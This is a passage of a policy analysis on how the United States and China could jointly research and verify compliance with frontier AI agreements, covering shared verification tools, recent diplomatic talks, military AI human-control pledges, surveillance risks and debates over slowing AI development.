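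The United States set a useful precedent in the early 1960s when it shared the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each side gained if the other's weapons couldn't go off without permission, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Verification equipment varies widely in how well it meets these two conditions. The table below assesses some of the tools a treaty might need against the four risks.

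| Research | Main risk | A sensible way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for hashing and wiping memory | Low, since neither makes AI more capable | Write it together and publish it |
| Network taps | One side hides a back door | Agree on a design, then let each side build and test its own |
| Exact replay of inference | Reveals how a company runs its models efficiently | Test it together on public models |
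| Attacks on monitoring equipment | Teaches the other side how to cheat | Attack separately and share flaws after fixing them |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Exposes dangerous knowledge and spoils the test | Share the method and keep the questions secret |
| Security features for AI chips | Helps the rival make better chips | Work only on a simple chip from an older factory |

Joint work can leak technology, as critics say, but the risk is small for several of the most useful projects. Refusing to cooperate also has a drawback, because a tool that only one side has examined may be useless in an agreement between the two sides.

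The United States and China don't always need to work together directly. The paper distinguishes coordination, in which each side pursues an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). For verification, American and Chinese laboratories could each build a tap to the same specification, then exchange the taps and try to break them.

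On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to do research that both countries would trust. In the running case, inspections seem to fit the oversight approach, zero-knowledge proofs the proof-based one, and network taps the infrastructure-based one.

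Proofs look like the easiest of these to study together, since each side can check the mathematics on its own without giving the other access to its facilities. Joint inspection trials could begin at a university cluster that holds nothing secret. Infrastructure is the hardest because someone has to manufacture and install equipment that both sides trust.

Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and the researchers expect to need more research, testing and talks with officials and companies before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept. Two of the contributors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the paper about cooperation between rivals, so the two papers' shared focus on joint verification research is not independent evidence. But the paper by Shih and colleagues does show that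 researchers from both countries can discuss the subject publicly and in detail.

### The talks as of early December 2026

The political opening is recent. After the presidents' May summit in Beijing, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter doesn't specify which limits should apply or how strict they should be.

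In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments can do this safely if they share their testing methods but not their hidden test questions.

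A week later, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, who would also review each incident afterward. The channel would let one government warn the other, but it wouldn't let the second check whether the first had failed to report an incident. It could still help verification, because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each could compare the other's warnings with its own intelligence.

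The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) China's public accounts are vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua's version, in which Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

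TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. No one could check compliance yet, because the two sides would first have to define a major military action and decide how much a human must do, such as whether an officer must approve each strike or only the whole campaign.

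Harack and colleagues discuss a scheme that might make part of this checkable. Each military would log its use of AI-enabled weapons, including who approved what and when. It would send the other side hashes that commit it to the contents of those logs, in daily or weekly batches to avoid revealing how many weapons were active. Years later, a neutral data center could examine selected records without showing them to either side.

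The scheme has serious gaps. A log could be false from the start, and a delay of years would reduce B's confidence. A record of approval also shows only that somebody pressed a button. The log would show compliance even if an officer approved every recommendation within two seconds, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Shenzhen understanding may still be worth having as a shared principle, but it is a poor first test for verification, and a rule about the work of particular data centers would be much better.

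### Surveillance and concentrated power

The equipment that reassures B could also help A's government watch its own people. To answer B's challenges, A's companies have to keep their users' prompts and the replies, and A's police might want to search them. Companies could encrypt the records and delete them after a fixed period, and a law could forbid using them for anything except answering B's challenges. Deletion would prevent B from rechecking old records with better software, but A's citizens would have good reason to insist on it.

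Harack and colleagues favor monitoring machines over using AI systems to watch key staff for violations, partly because machines are simpler than people and much easier to count. They also see two large problems with monitoring staff. Spies would have a strong motive to break into a system with access to everything those people do, and the monitoring wouldn't show that nobody else was doing forbidden work.

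Verification could also concentrate power in whoever runs it. One of the Institute for Progress's five criteria for good policy is to avoid a regulatory apparatus that a small set of companies could misuse. AIVEC fits that criterion awkwardly, because the largest AI companies would help choose the tools and could favor ones that smaller rivals can't afford. Public code, seats for outside researchers and an exemption for small clusters would reduce this risk. Tools that can only report what happened are also safer than ones that can switch chips off.

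### Could preparation lead to worse limits?

A government that can verify a limit is more likely to impose one, and the limit may be a bad idea. Fist and colleagues worry that regulators might implement a slowdown badly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, designed a far-reaching agreement, with verification as a key part, that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some research until developers could proceed safely. Someone who thinks such a treaty would deprive the world of new medicines has a reason to oppose the tools that would make it work.

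The Institute for Progress replies that governments may act anyway if a serious accident frightens the public, and that without better tools they will have only crude options. States can already verify a broad shutdown, but they can't yet verify a rule that bans only one dangerous kind of training, so research would help more with narrow limits than with broad ones.

This reply is good but incomplete. Narrow limits are easier to accept, so better verification probably makes some kind of limit more likely, and governments could tighten it later. Anyone who expects nearly every limit to do harm should still oppose the research. Supporting the tools while arguing about each limit separately makes more sense for people who are unsure.

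### Preparing without a commitment to slow down

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to slow AI development. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump has spoken of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead". The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers, on 16 November, three days before the meeting.

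A larger lead over China may not make the United States more willing to slow down. Some people in Washington argue that the country could do so once it was further ahead, but when Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes much of the problem to anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. If she is right, even a verification system that works perfectly could go unused. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter chip controls alongside talks with China, partly to gain leverage, but China could reasonably take the controls as a sign that Washington wants an advantage more than an agreement.

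ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about slowing down, but its argument makes verification look less urgent. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Slower American progress would give them less to copy, so the United States might be able to regulate its own companies without losing its lead or needing an agreement with China.

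American rules could work for a while, but they wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from eventually building an equally dangerous system. The Institute for Progress estimates that the compute needed for a given result in the main stage of training may be falling at least tenfold each year. A delay of more than a year or two would probably require an agreement with China, and therefore a way to verify compliance.

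Politics could also change faster than engineers can build verification systems. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Democrats, who will control Congress next year, want action on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Even if no agreement follows, chip registries would help catch smugglers, and customers could use replay to check which model they were paying for. A data center that both governments guard has few other uses, so it makes sense to spend only on small trials of it until at least one government shows real interest.
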